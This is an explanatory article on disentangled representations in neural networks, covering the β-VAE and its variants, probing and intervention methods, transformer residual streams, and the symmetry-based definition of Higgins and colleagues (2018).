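# Disentangled object representations in neural networks, from the β-VAE to trained transformers

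## What does it mean for a representation to be disentangled?

In machine learning, a disentangled representation is a description of an input, usually an image, in which separate properties of the subject occupy separate parts of the description. A neural network receives a photograph of a cup as thousands of pixel values, many of which change if the cup moves slightly or the light dims. No single pixel represents the cup's position or colour. A disentangled representation would keep position in one part and colour in another, so repainting the cup would change only the colour part. Researchers call properties that can vary independently, such as shape, colour, position and size, factors of variation.

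A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on a new list. The list at a given layer is the network's representation, or code, of the input at that layer. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room, 500 numbers fix a point in a 500-dimensional space. This is a vector space, which means its points can be added together and scaled. The geometry matters because the next layer works by weighted sums, and a weighted sum measures how far a point lies along some direction.

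Disentanglement is a property of the form in which a representation holds information. Two representations can hold the same information but differ greatly in how easy they are to use. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (Higgins, Racanière and Rezende, 2022) compares this to the adoption of decimal numerals, which let people do a much wider range of calculations efficiently even though the numbers carried no more information than before.

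### Four objects and two numbers

Suppose that every picture shows one object, either red or blue and either a square or a circle, and that a network encodes each picture as two numbers. The first number is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. (With several objects in a picture, the code must also record which colour goes with which shape.) The four possible codes are points in a plane, and rotating them anticlockwise by 45 degrees about the origin gives a second code for the same pictures.

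| Object | Plain code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Red circle | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Blue square | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

The rotation loses no information. Adding the two rotated numbers and dividing by 1.41 gives the colour, and subtracting the first from the second and dividing by 1.41 gives the shape. For the red square, both calculations give the original value of 1.

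Changing only the colour is harder in the rotated code. In the plain code, overwriting the first number turns the red square, (1, 1), into a blue square, (−1, 1). In the rotated code, the red square is at (0, 1.41) and the blue square is at (−1.41, 0), so both numbers have to change. Overwriting only the first gives (−1.41, 1.41), which doesn't match any of the four objects. Rotating this back by 45 degrees gives a colour of 0, halfway between red and blue, and a shape of 2, twice the value for a square.

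### Single units, subspaces and statistical independence

On the strict reading of disentanglement, each factor has its own unit, meaning a single number in the code. The rotated code does not meet this definition. In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) describe this one-to-one correspondence between factors and dimensions of the code as the most common understanding of the term.

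Under a looser definition, each factor needs only its own subspace, a set of directions that need not line up with any unit. The rotated code meets this definition. Subtracting 1.41 from both numbers turns the red square into the blue square and the red circle into the blue circle. Colour lies along one diagonal of the plane and shape along the other, so anyone who knows the diagonals can change colour without changing shape. A subspace can also have several dimensions. For example, a colour mixed from red, green and blue light takes three numbers, none of which specifies the colour by itself.

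Some codes have no separate direction for each property, as a third code for the same four objects shows. Its first number is still colour, but its second is the colour number multiplied by the shape number. The red square is then (1, 1), the red circle (1, −1), the blue square (−1, −1) and the blue circle (−1, 1). Each object still has its own code, so no information is lost. But turning a red square blue lowers both numbers, while turning a red circle blue lowers the first and raises the second. No direction represents shape by itself, even after a rotation, so this code is entangled on either reading.

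People often mistake statistical independence for disentanglement. Two numbers are statistically independent if knowing one doesn't help you guess the other. The two numbers of the product code are independent when the four objects are equally common, but the code is still entangled. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) points out that standard methods such as principal component analysis can produce independent components, but that these do not in general line up with the factors that produced the data.

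The numbers in a disentangled code can also be dependent, because real factors are rarely independent. Roth and colleagues give the examples of bananas, which are more often yellow than red, and cows, which are more often on grass than on sand. Take a hundred pictures with 40 red squares, 10 red circles, 10 blue squares and 40 blue circles. In the plain code, the two numbers are now dependent, since a red object is a square four times out of five, but the code is still disentangled. In the product code, the second number is +1 for 40 of the 50 red objects and for 40 of the 50 blue ones, so the two numbers are independent. A learning method that rewarded independence would therefore choose the product code, which is entangled. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) shows more generally that if the true factors are correlated and the model assumes that they are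 independent, a disentangled code can never reach the best attainable likelihood (the probability that the model assigns to the data), so training favours entangled codes.

### The informal definition and the reasons for wanting it

*Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012), a review that later papers usually cite by its journal date of 2013, did much to popularize the idea. It describes the goal but gives no formula for it. An image arises from light sources, the shapes of objects and the materials of their surfaces. These factors interact; for example, a shadow falling across an object can look like an edge. But they tend to change independently of one another, and only a few change from one moment to the next. According to the review, a good representation separates as many of the factors as possible and discards as little information as is practical.

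Disentangling differs from an older aim, invariance. An invariant code for recognising cups gives the same answer wherever the cup stands by discarding its position. That works for recognition, but a robot that has to pick up the cup needs to know where it is. Bengio and colleagues argue that we usually can't know in advance which factors a later task will require, so it is safer to keep them all and separate them.

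*Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), a follow-up essay by Bengio, comes closest to a test of how separate the factors should be: a simple, ideally linear, transformation should recover each factor from the code, ideally using only a few of the code's elements. The rotated code above passes the first part of this test but fails the second, since reading each factor takes both numbers. In the 2017 paper, Higgins and colleagues credit the review with a stricter version, in which "single latent units are sensitive to changes in single generative factors" and relatively insensitive to changes in the others. But in the review itself, some factors are expected to take a group of numbers, such as the position of an object in space. The two wordings differ on whether a factor may occupy several units, which later papers also disagreed about.

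People wanted disentangled codes chiefly because they hoped to reuse them. If shape, colour and position are already separate, a new task that depends on shape leaves little to learn, and the 2013 essay describes disentangling as almost solving in advance any task relevant to the data. People also hoped that these codes would handle new combinations of factors. In the β-VAE paper's example, a program that draws a small green apple can equally well draw a small red apple or a big green one, and a classifier that relied on the shape part of a disentangled code would work as well on all three. Such a code is also readable, because a person or a very simple classifier can find a factor without untangling anything first. In 2017 these benefits were expectations, and the β-VAE paper says that disentangled representations "could boost" performance on such problems.

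### Two papers that are easy to run together

The 2017 paper that introduced the β-VAE, a network design with a training objective, judged the method by whether single units tracked single factors. The formal definition of disentanglement came a year later, in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018). Under that definition, a code is disentangled if different transformations of the world affect separate subspaces of the code, which can have any dimension and orientation.

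Mix-ups between the 2017 β-VAE paper and the 2018 definition paper are partly explained by their shared origins. Irina Higgins is first author of both, Loic Matthey and Alexander Lerchner co-authored both, and everyone on either paper worked at DeepMind. The 2018 paper describes its contribution as theoretical and proposes no learning algorithm. Its example of a trained network is an existing descendant of the β-VAE. The β-VAE's training objective does not contain the 2018 definition, and the two standards can give different results for the same code. The rotated code, for example, fails the 2017 test of one unit per factor but satisfies the 2018 definition.

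### Autoencoders and transformers

The β-VAE is a type of autoencoder, a network with two halves. The encoder turns an image into a code, typically a short one, and the decoder redraws the image from the code alone. Each number in the code is called a latent unit. Training adjusts both halves to reduce the difference between the original and the copy, so it requires no labels. Good copies do not guarantee a disentangled code, since a flexible enough decoder could redraw the four objects equally well from the plain, the rotated or the product code. The β-VAE therefore adds a penalty on the information in the code, multiplied by a number β greater than 1.

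The transformer, the design behind current language models and many vision models, has no such penalty and no short code in the middle. It cuts its input into pieces called tokens: words or parts of words in a text, square patches in an image. Each token starts as a vector, its embedding. Every layer then computes an update for each token's vector and adds it on. Attention modules carry information from one token to another, and small networks called MLPs process each token by itself. The running total is the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, its value after layer ℓ is

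$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{attention output}_k + \text{MLP output}_k),$$

where h₀ is the embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and a layer can leave information in one subspace for a later layer to pick up, while other layers write elsewhere.

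Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. For a transformer, then, the choice between the plain code and the rotated code makes no difference in principle, and subspaces are the natural place to look for disentanglement. In practice, however, Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* reports that individual coordinates are special to some degree, and provisionally attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm. Single neurons inside the layers are also unreliable units of analysis. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human, which is one reason researchers have increasingly turned to directions and other geometric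 structures.

### Probes and interventions

To find out what a trained network's vectors contain, researchers commonly use a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as colour from those vectors. They run labelled images through the network without changing it, record the vectors at one layer, train the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. If the classifier predicts the colour correctly for the held-out images, the vectors contain information about colour.

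How much that means depends on the probe. A linear probe, which compares one weighted sum with a threshold, reads colour and shape perfectly from both the plain and the rotated code. On the product code it can get the shape right for at most three of the four objects, while a slightly stronger probe that can multiply two numbers gets all four. Some of the success may therefore come from the probe's own computation. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a 2020 result by Voita and Titov, in which probes at one layer reached 97.5 per cent accuracy on the real task and 91.9 per cent on a control task. The gap was much wider on a measure that also counts the effort of extracting the labels, with 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control.

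A deeper limitation, central to Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), is that the probe is a separate model, so its success doesn't show whether the original network uses the information. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example in which a network adds three numbers. When the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, the hidden layer holds 5 (the sum of the first two), 9 (the sum of all three) and 4 (the last one). The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the network outputs the 9. A probe would always find the partial sum, here 5, in the hidden layer, but changing that 5 to 100 would leave the output at 9.

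Replacing the 5 with 100 is an intervention, meaning that the experimenter changes part of the network's internal vectors during a run, lets the run finish, and compares the output with the original. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes the common form, in which a probe first locates a property and the experimenter then removes or alters it. Elazar and colleagues published a version called amnesic probing in 2021. They deleted the directions that linear probes could use to detect a property and, as a control, deleted the same number of random directions. They concluded that how well a probe detects a property does not correlate with how much the property matters to the task.

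A probe shows that information is present, and an intervention can show that the network uses it. To show disentanglement, the intervention must change the chosen property in the output and leave the others unchanged. If a network stores objects in the product code and answers questions about them, a probe for colour will score 100 per cent, because the first number is the colour. But if we overwrite that number in the red square's code, changing (1, 1) to (−1, 1), the network will answer that the object is blue, as intended, and also that it is a circle.

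## How does the β-VAE separate factors such as position and size?

The β-VAE is a small change to the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. An ordinary autoencoder maps an image to a single point in the code space, while a VAE maps it to a fuzzy region. The VAE's training objective includes a penalty that grows as the region gets smaller and the code more informative. The β-VAE multiplies this penalty by β.

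### From an image to a code and back

Take a black image of 64 by 64 pixels with a white heart on it, and a VAE with ten latent units. The encoder outputs twenty numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each unit. Together they describe a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on μ, with σ as its width. The network then draws one value for each unit j:

$$z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \eta_j,$$

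where η is a fresh random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decoder receives only the ten drawn values. For each of the 4,096 pixels, it outputs a probability that the pixel is white.

Training requires calculating how a small change in each weight would change the result, which is difficult if a random choice happens in the middle of the network. Writing the draw as a sum avoids this problem, because the randomness comes from outside the network and the drawn value depends smoothly on μ and σ. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per image was enough if each training step used a large enough batch, for example 100 images.

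Training maximises an objective with two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

Here x is the image, z is the code, and q(z|x) is the encoder's bell curves. The first term is the average log-probability that the decoder assigns to the actual pixels, so it is higher for better copies. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's bell curves are from a fixed probability distribution, the prior p(z), in which the units are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log-probability of the image under the model.

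For a single Gaussian unit, the KL divergence has a simple formula:

$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

A unit with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image adds nothing to the KL penalty, but it gives the decoder only noise. A unit with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 adds ½(1 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61), or about 2.3 nats. A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits, so 2.3 nats is roughly the information in one decimal digit. Halving the standard deviation to 0.05 makes the unit more precise but adds about 0.7 nats to the penalty, so it is worth doing only if it raises the log-probability of the pixels by more than 0.7.

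### From a limit to a price

Higgins and colleagues began with a limit on the information in the code. They asked for the best reconstruction that keeps the KL divergence below some cap ε:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)) < \varepsilon.$$

A standard method for such problems, due to Lagrange and extended to inequalities by Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, replaces the limit with a price β for each nat:

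$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\,\big(D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)) - \varepsilon\big).$$

Multiplying out the bracket gives a term βε, which does not depend on the network's weights and can be dropped. What remains is the β-VAE objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

With β = 1, this is the ordinary VAE. With β = 4, the penalty for the unit that added 2.3 nats rises to 9.2, and halving its standard deviation has to improve the reconstruction term by about 2.8 nats instead of 0.7 to offset the added penalty. An unused unit still adds no penalty, so units that would improve the reconstruction only slightly tend to stay unused.

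This formula has no term for position, size or any other factor of variation. Higgins and colleagues hypothesised that a large β would favour an efficient code, and that the prior's independent units would push the network towards representing independent factors separately.

The right β depends on the dataset and the network, so it also has to be found by trial. The reconstruction term is summed over pixels and the KL term over units, so Higgins and colleagues define a normalised β, which is β multiplied by the number of units and divided by the number of pixel values. Even on this scale, the settings they used range from about 0.01 for simple white shapes to about 0.65 for colour photographs of faces.

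### What the 2017 experiments found

Higgins and colleagues first judged the method by eye. They encoded an image, moved one latent unit from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and looked at the redrawn images. This is called a latent traversal. If only the angle of the head changes across these images, the unit represents that angle. They compared the β-VAE with the plain VAE, InfoGAN and DC-IGN. InfoGAN also learns without labels. It generates images from random numbers, and its training rewards images from which a second network can recover some of those numbers. DC-IGN is partly supervised and needs information about the factors it should learn.

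On computer-generated faces, all the networks separated the lighting from the vertical angle of the head, but the β-VAE (β = 20) covered a wider range of horizontal angles than the others. On pictures of chairs, the β-VAE (β = 5) had separate units for viewing angle, width and leg style, while the plain VAE changed width and leg style together. Each InfoGAN model captured either the angle or the width, and DC-IGN could not learn unlabelled factors such as width. The β-VAE also drew an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination that does not occur in the dataset.

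The third dataset was CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, for which β was set to 250. In the plain VAE, turning the head also changed the person's expression, glasses and gender. The β-VAE separated head angle, expression and hairstyle, and had units for skin colour and colour saturation. It did not cleanly isolate sunglasses, though InfoGAN sometimes did. The paper counts another β-VAE unit as a discovered factor, but that unit changes age and gender together, from an elderly man to a younger woman.

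These pictures show that the β-VAE could separate factors in photographs, but they are weak evidence for ranking the methods. The InfoGAN and DC-IGN images came from those methods' own papers. Kim and Mnih (2018) note in *Disentangling by Factorising* that traversals are useful for spotting failures, but that a reliable comparison would require inspecting many of them across different starting images and training runs.

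For a more controlled test, Higgins and colleagues made a dataset in which they knew every factor. The dataset, which later papers usually call dSprites, has 737,280 black-and-white images, one for each combination of 3 shapes (heart, oval and square), 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. In a β-VAE trained on these images with β = 4 and ten latent units, one unit encoded horizontal position, another vertical position, a third size, and two more rotation. Higgins and colleagues report no unit for shape, and describe the result as good but not perfect.

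The two units for rotation make sense because angles wrap around. A heart at 350 degrees looks much like a heart at 10 degrees, but a single number from 0 to 360 would put them at opposite ends of the scale. Two numbers can represent angles as points on a circle, where the two hearts are close together, and the learned units resembled the sine and cosine of an angle. They also followed the symmetry of each shape, going through one cycle per full turn for the heart, two for the oval and four for the square. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so no network could tell those rotations apart. This code breaks the rule of one unit per factor, although rotation still has its own two-dimensional subspace.

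In the plain VAE, by contrast, all but one of the units mixed at least two factors. On a measure devised for the 2017 paper, the plain VAE scored 62 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for the β-VAE.

### Too little β and too much

As β increases, disentanglement first rises and then falls. When β is low, the penalty on information is small, so the network is under little pressure to use its units efficiently. When β is too high, the code can't hold all the information needed to represent the factors. Higgins and colleagues argue that the network then mixes several factors together, which entangles the code again. Larger codes needed a higher β.

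Disentanglement also depended on the spacing of the training examples. It fell when the factors took fewer, more widely spaced values, so that neighbouring images differed by more pixels. The smaller number of images does not fully explain this drop, because the model still learned a disentangled code from a subset of about 55 per cent of the images, chosen to keep the differences between neighbours small.

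Raising β makes the reconstructions blurrier. If the white heart is a few pixels out of place, many pixels are wrong, so position is worth encoding even when β is high. A detail that affects only a few pixels may not be worth encoding, and the decoder then draws an average of the possibilities. Higgins and colleagues found that the sharpest reconstructions often came from entangled codes, so reconstruction quality is a poor guide for choosing β. Although the network trains without labels, they recommended choosing β by using a small set of labelled factors or by inspecting the traversals by eye.

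Vu, Wan and Wei (2026), in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, give a different explanation for the falling side of the curve. They analysed a simplified β-VAE with a linear encoder and decoder and only Gaussian distributions. They proved that for any β above 1, repeated updates shrink the encoder's response to the image towards zero, until the code contains no information about the factors. Disentanglement scores drop because this information is lost.

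They also trained deep networks on dSprites and two other datasets with β between 1 and 256. The scores peaked at intermediate values of β and then fell, more gradually than in the linear model. The theorem helps explain the decline at high β but not the peak, because the linear model would collapse at every β above 1.

### Raising the information limit during training

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018), from the same group at DeepMind, treats each latent unit as a noisy channel. The KL divergence, averaged over the images, is an upper limit on the information the channels can carry. Keeping it low forces the bell curves that encode different images to overlap, so the decoder sometimes receives a value that would fit another image better. The resulting reconstruction error is smallest when the two images look alike, so training favours a code that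 places similar images close together.

They illustrated this with images of a single blurred spot that could move horizontally and vertically. A plain VAE spread the position over four units, and in places a small change in one unit made the spot jump or produced two spots. A β-VAE with β = 150 used two units, and changing them moved the spot smoothly.

Burgess and colleagues then measured which factors help reconstruction most when capacity is limited. They gave a decoder the true factors of dSprites through noisy channels and slowly raised the total information limit from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, only the two position factors received capacity. Size followed at about 6 nats. The reconstructions showed the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right rotation by 23.8. Because the network received the factors already separated, the experiment shows the order in which they become useful for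 reconstruction, but not that a network would separate them by itself.

The repair applies the same schedule to a β-VAE that sees only images. Its objective replaces the fixed price with a target C for the KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \gamma\,\big|D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)) - C\big|.$$

With γ set to 1,000, each nat of difference between the KL divergence and C adds 1,000 to the loss, so the divergence stays close to C. For dSprites, C rose from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. The network can therefore encode very little at first, as under a high β, but has enough capacity for sharp reconstructions by the end. On a coloured version of dSprites, separate units encoded vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape and rotation, three more encoded colour, and two were unused. The reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye. *A Sober Look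 at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) calls this version AnnealedVAE.

### Splitting the penalty

Two other groups kept the weight fixed but applied it to only part of the KL term. Kim and Mnih noted that the average KL divergence is the sum of two quantities. One is the mutual information between image and code, which measures how much the code reveals about the image. The other is the distance between the prior and the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. A high β penalises both, but penalising the mutual information is what blurs the reconstructions.

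Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the second quantity again, which gives three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j D_{KL}(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)).$$

The β-VAE's KL penalty, averaged over the data, can be split into three parts. The first is the mutual information between the input and the latent units. The second, the total correlation, measures how strongly the units depend on one another and is zero when they are independent. The third measures how far each unit's distribution, taken by itself, departs from the prior.

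Suppose that the four objects in the earlier example (red or blue, square or circle) are equally common and that the code has no noise. In the plain code, the colour and shape numbers are independent, so the total correlation is 0. In the code rotated by 45 degrees, the second number is 0 exactly when the first is not, and the total correlation is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Both codes identify the object, so they have the same mutual information with the image, about 1.39 nats. An extra penalty on total correlation therefore favours the plain code without increasing the penalty on mutual information. It does not rule out the product code, whose numbers are also independent.

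Kim and Mnih built FactorVAE on this idea, and Chen and colleagues built the β-TCVAE. The two objectives are equivalent, as the weights on the three parts show.

| Method | Mutual information | Total correlation | Per-unit KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| β-VAE | β | β | β |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 |

FactorVAE and the β-TCVAE differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which would take a pass through the entire dataset to compute exactly. FactorVAE takes a batch of codes and shuffles each unit's values separately among the images, which removes any dependence between units. A second network learns to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones, and the better it does this, the higher the estimate. The β-TCVAE applies a weighted formula to each batch and needs no second network.

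On dSprites, FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 on Kim and Mnih's disentanglement score, against 0.73 for the β-VAE at about the same reconstruction error. Neither method reliably captured shape. On a dataset of coloured three-dimensional scenes, their best average scores were similar, and FactorVAE's reconstructions were slightly more accurate. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE also achieved a better trade-off than the β-VAE. On the chairs, it picked up two subtler properties, the material and the rotation of the legs on swivel chairs.

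Results still varied a lot between training runs. About half of the β-TCVAE's runs could do poorly, even though the runs differed only in their random starting point. FactorVAE's performance also depended on the type of network. Chen and colleagues found that FactorVAE did worse than the β-VAE on dSprites when the network had fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer.

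The proposed fixes rest on different explanations of why the β-VAE separates factors. Burgess and colleagues attribute the separation mainly to the limit on information, which makes the network encode the most useful factors first. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the penalty on total correlation. When they removed the penalty on mutual information, they saw no significant difference in performance. This suggests that an extra penalty on information is unnecessary when total correlation is heavily penalized, but it doesn't show which penalty was responsible for the separation in the original β-VAE, where β multiplies both.

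### What became of the β-VAE

By 2025, the β-VAE was mainly a baseline for new methods to beat. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) describes it as the simplest baseline for disentanglement without labels. The paper's own method, Cliff, adds a term to the β-VAE objective, as does its main competitor, the Hausdorff method of Roth and colleagues. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) still trains β-VAEs as part of a standard benchmark, using six values of β from 1 to 16 and ten random starts for each. The β-VAE also has users outside this field. *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026) discusses it with the same warning about blurred reconstructions.

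Researchers are still trying to fix the objective. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) breaks the total correlation into smaller parts. *Denoising Multi-Beta VAE* (2025) trains one model on 500 values of β between 0 and 1, so that users can pick the best value for each dataset afterwards. Vu and colleagues add a separate penalty on the squared reconstruction error. In their tests, reconstructions and disentanglement scores deteriorated less at high β, though they acknowledge that an informative code may still not match the true factors. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, take up the older question of why VAEs match the true factors as often as they do, and point to factors that change the image in mutually perpendicular directions.

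The best results now come from other image generators, particularly diffusion and flow-matching models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. On MPI3D-toy, a standard synthetic dataset, *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) reports 0.931 on Kim and Mnih's score, compared with 0.410 for the best VAE-based method. The method in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) also clearly outperformed FactorVAE. The paper attributes this partly to a diffusion decoder, which is more expressive than a VAE's, and partly to giving each factor a whole vector instead of a single unit.

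## How do Higgins et al. (2018) define a disentangled representation?

Researchers tested the β-VAE and its successors on factors they had listed themselves, such as the position, size and rotation of a white shape, but they had no agreed rule for what counts as a factor. Higgins et al. (2018) add that researchers also disagreed about whether one factor may take up several dimensions, and whether a disentangled representation has a single correct set of axes. Their definition addresses all three questions by starting from the ways the world can change. Position and colour are separate factors because either can change while the other stays the same.

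The approach comes from physics, where Noether's theorem ties every conservation law to a continuous symmetry. Conservation of momentum, for example, comes from symmetry under shifts in space. In 1962, Gell-Mann used the symmetries of known particles to predict a new one, and experimenters observed it two years later.

### Symmetries, groups and actions

A symmetry transformation is a change that leaves some property the same. An apple moved from a table to a bag changes position but is still an apple.

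A group is a set of changes that obeys four rules. Making one change after another is equivalent to a single change in the set. When three changes are made in order, combining the first two beforehand gives the same result as combining the last two. Doing nothing counts as a change in the set. For every change, the set also contains one that undoes it. In their 2022 review, Higgins and colleagues give the example of a Rubik's cube. Any sequence of turns is itself a transformation of the cube, and making the opposite turns in reverse order undoes it. The turns move the colours, but each face of the cube still has nine squares.

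A group action specifies what each change does to a particular kind of thing. For example, the same group of quarter turns and reflections can act on a small grey picture or a large colour one. In the 2018 definition, the same group acts on both the world and the code.

The last concept in the definition is the direct product, which combines smaller groups that don't interfere with one another. Suppose three tables each hold a cube and a pyramid. You can shuffle the cubes among the tables without moving the pyramids, or the pyramids without moving the cubes, and the order of the two shuffles doesn't matter. The group of all these rearrangements is the direct product of two subgroups, one for the cubes and one for the pyramids.

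### The three conditions

Let W be the set of world states, for example every combination of an object's position and colour. A camera or graphics program turns each state into an image, and an encoder turns the image into a code in a space Z. The function f covers the whole route from state to code. Suppose also that a group G acts on the world and is a direct product of subgroups G₁, …, Gₙ. Higgins and colleagues call the representation disentangled with respect to this decomposition if:

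1. G also acts on Z, so every change to the world has a matching change to the code.
2. The function f is equivariant, which means that for every change g and every state w,

$$f(g \cdot w) = g \cdot f(w).$$

3. Z splits into parts Z₁, …, Zₙ, and each subgroup Gᵢ changes only its own part Zᵢ.

The left side of the equation applies g to the world and then encodes the result with f, while the right side encodes the original state with f and then applies g to the code. If g is "paint it blue", encoding the repainted object has to give the same result as applying the "blue" operation to the original object's code.

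The first two conditions are easy to meet when every state has its own code, but the third is demanding. For the first two, we can find the matching change for any code by looking up its state, changing the state and encoding the result.

In the linear version of the definition, each change must also multiply the code by a matrix. Higgins and colleagues argue that an agent could then learn the effects of its own moves much more efficiently.

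### A grid world with four steps

The paper's main example is a grid containing one object, which can step left, right, up or down and can change its hue one step at a time around a colour wheel. An object that steps off one edge reappears at the opposite edge. The horizontal position x, the vertical position y and the hue c each cycle through N values, so there are 64 world states when N = 4. The group is a direct product of three subgroups, one each for x, y and c.

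Higgins and colleagues write down a linear disentangled code for this world, consisting of three complex numbers:

$$f(x, y, c) = \left(\omega^x,\; \omega^y,\; \omega^c\right), \qquad \text{where } \omega = e^{2\pi i/N}.$$

A complex number is a point in a plane, and multiplying it by ω rotates it 1/N of a full turn around the origin. For N = 4, ω is i, which gives a quarter turn, and the code is (iˣ, iʸ, iᶜ).

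Take an object at x = 3, y = 1 with hue 2. Its code is (−i, i, −1). One step right takes it off the edge and back to x = 0, and the code of the new state is (1, i, −1). The matching operation on the code is

$$(z_x, z_y, z_c) \mapsto (i\,z_x,\; z_y,\; z_c).$$

It multiplies the first number in the old code by i, which turns −i into 1. The other two numbers stay the same because the second depends only on y and the third only on hue, and a step right changes neither. Both routes therefore end at (1, i, −1).

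A computer stores each complex number as two real ones, so this code has six dimensions. A single real number per circle would not be enough for a linear code. The only linear operation on one real number is multiplication by a constant, so each step right would multiply it by some constant a. Four steps right must bring the object back to its start, so a⁴ = 1, and a is either 1 or −1. If a = 1, all four positions get the same code, and if a = −1, they share two codes.

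The paper also reports what a trained network found. CCI-VAE, the version of the β-VAE whose information limit rises during training, learned from images of such a world. It gave x, y and hue one number each, with a code of roughly (λₓx, λᵧy, λ_c c), where each λ is a constant. The two codes treat horizontal position differently:

| Position x | Circular code (complex) | Circular code (two real numbers) | CCI-VAE's code (approximate) |
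|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | i | (0, 1) | λ |
| 2 | −1 | (−1, 0) | 2λ |
| 3 | −i | (0, −1) | 3λ |

CCI-VAE's code separates the factors, but it isn't linear, because a step right adds λ instead of multiplying by a matrix. The code also loses the world's circular structure, since positions 3 and 0 are neighbours in the world but lie at opposite ends of the code's scale. Higgins and colleagues accept the code as a good approximation. Their basic definition allows the change in the code that matches a step to follow an arbitrary rule, including one that jumps from 3λ back to 0, but the network did not learn such a rule.

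Linearity alone doesn't guarantee disentanglement. Suppose a code represents position x and hue c with the single number iˣ⁺ᶜ. A step right and a one-step change in hue both multiply this number by i. Both act linearly, but the code doesn't separate position from hue.

### Dimensions, axes and rotations

The 2018 definition allows a factor to be represented by as many dimensions as necessary. The β-VAE's use of two units for rotation in dSprites is therefore not a flaw, and the linear version of the definition would lead us to expect it.

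The definition also doesn't depend on the choice of axes. If we rotate the whole six-dimensional code of the grid world, it still contains three planes, one for each kind of move, although they no longer line up with single units.

Some factors that seem separate are not, including a solid object's rotations about the x, y and z axes. A disentangled code can't have one part for each axis, because the result of two turns depends on their order. Suppose an arrow points up, with the x axis running to the right and the y axis running away from you. A quarter turn about x tips the arrow towards you, and a quarter turn about y then spins it on its own axis, leaving it pointing at you. In the opposite order, the turn about y tips the arrow to the right, and the turn about x leaves it pointing that way.

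If a code had separate parts for the two rotations, the x turn would change only the first part and the y turn only the second, so both orders would give the same final code. But the arrow's final position depends on the order, so two different positions would share one code. Higgins and colleagues conclude that the three rotations have to share one subspace. That subspace can still be separate from colour, since repainting an object and turning it gives the same result in either order.

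### Which decomposition?

A code is disentangled only with respect to a particular decomposition of the group, and most groups have several. The moves in the grid world split into x, y and hue, or into position and hue. Suppose a code numbers the 16 cells of the grid from 0 to 15, row by row, and stores hue separately. It is disentangled if position counts as one factor, but not if x and y count separately. Higgins and colleagues see this as an advantage because different tasks need different levels of detail, and finding a forest, for example, doesn't require representing each tree.

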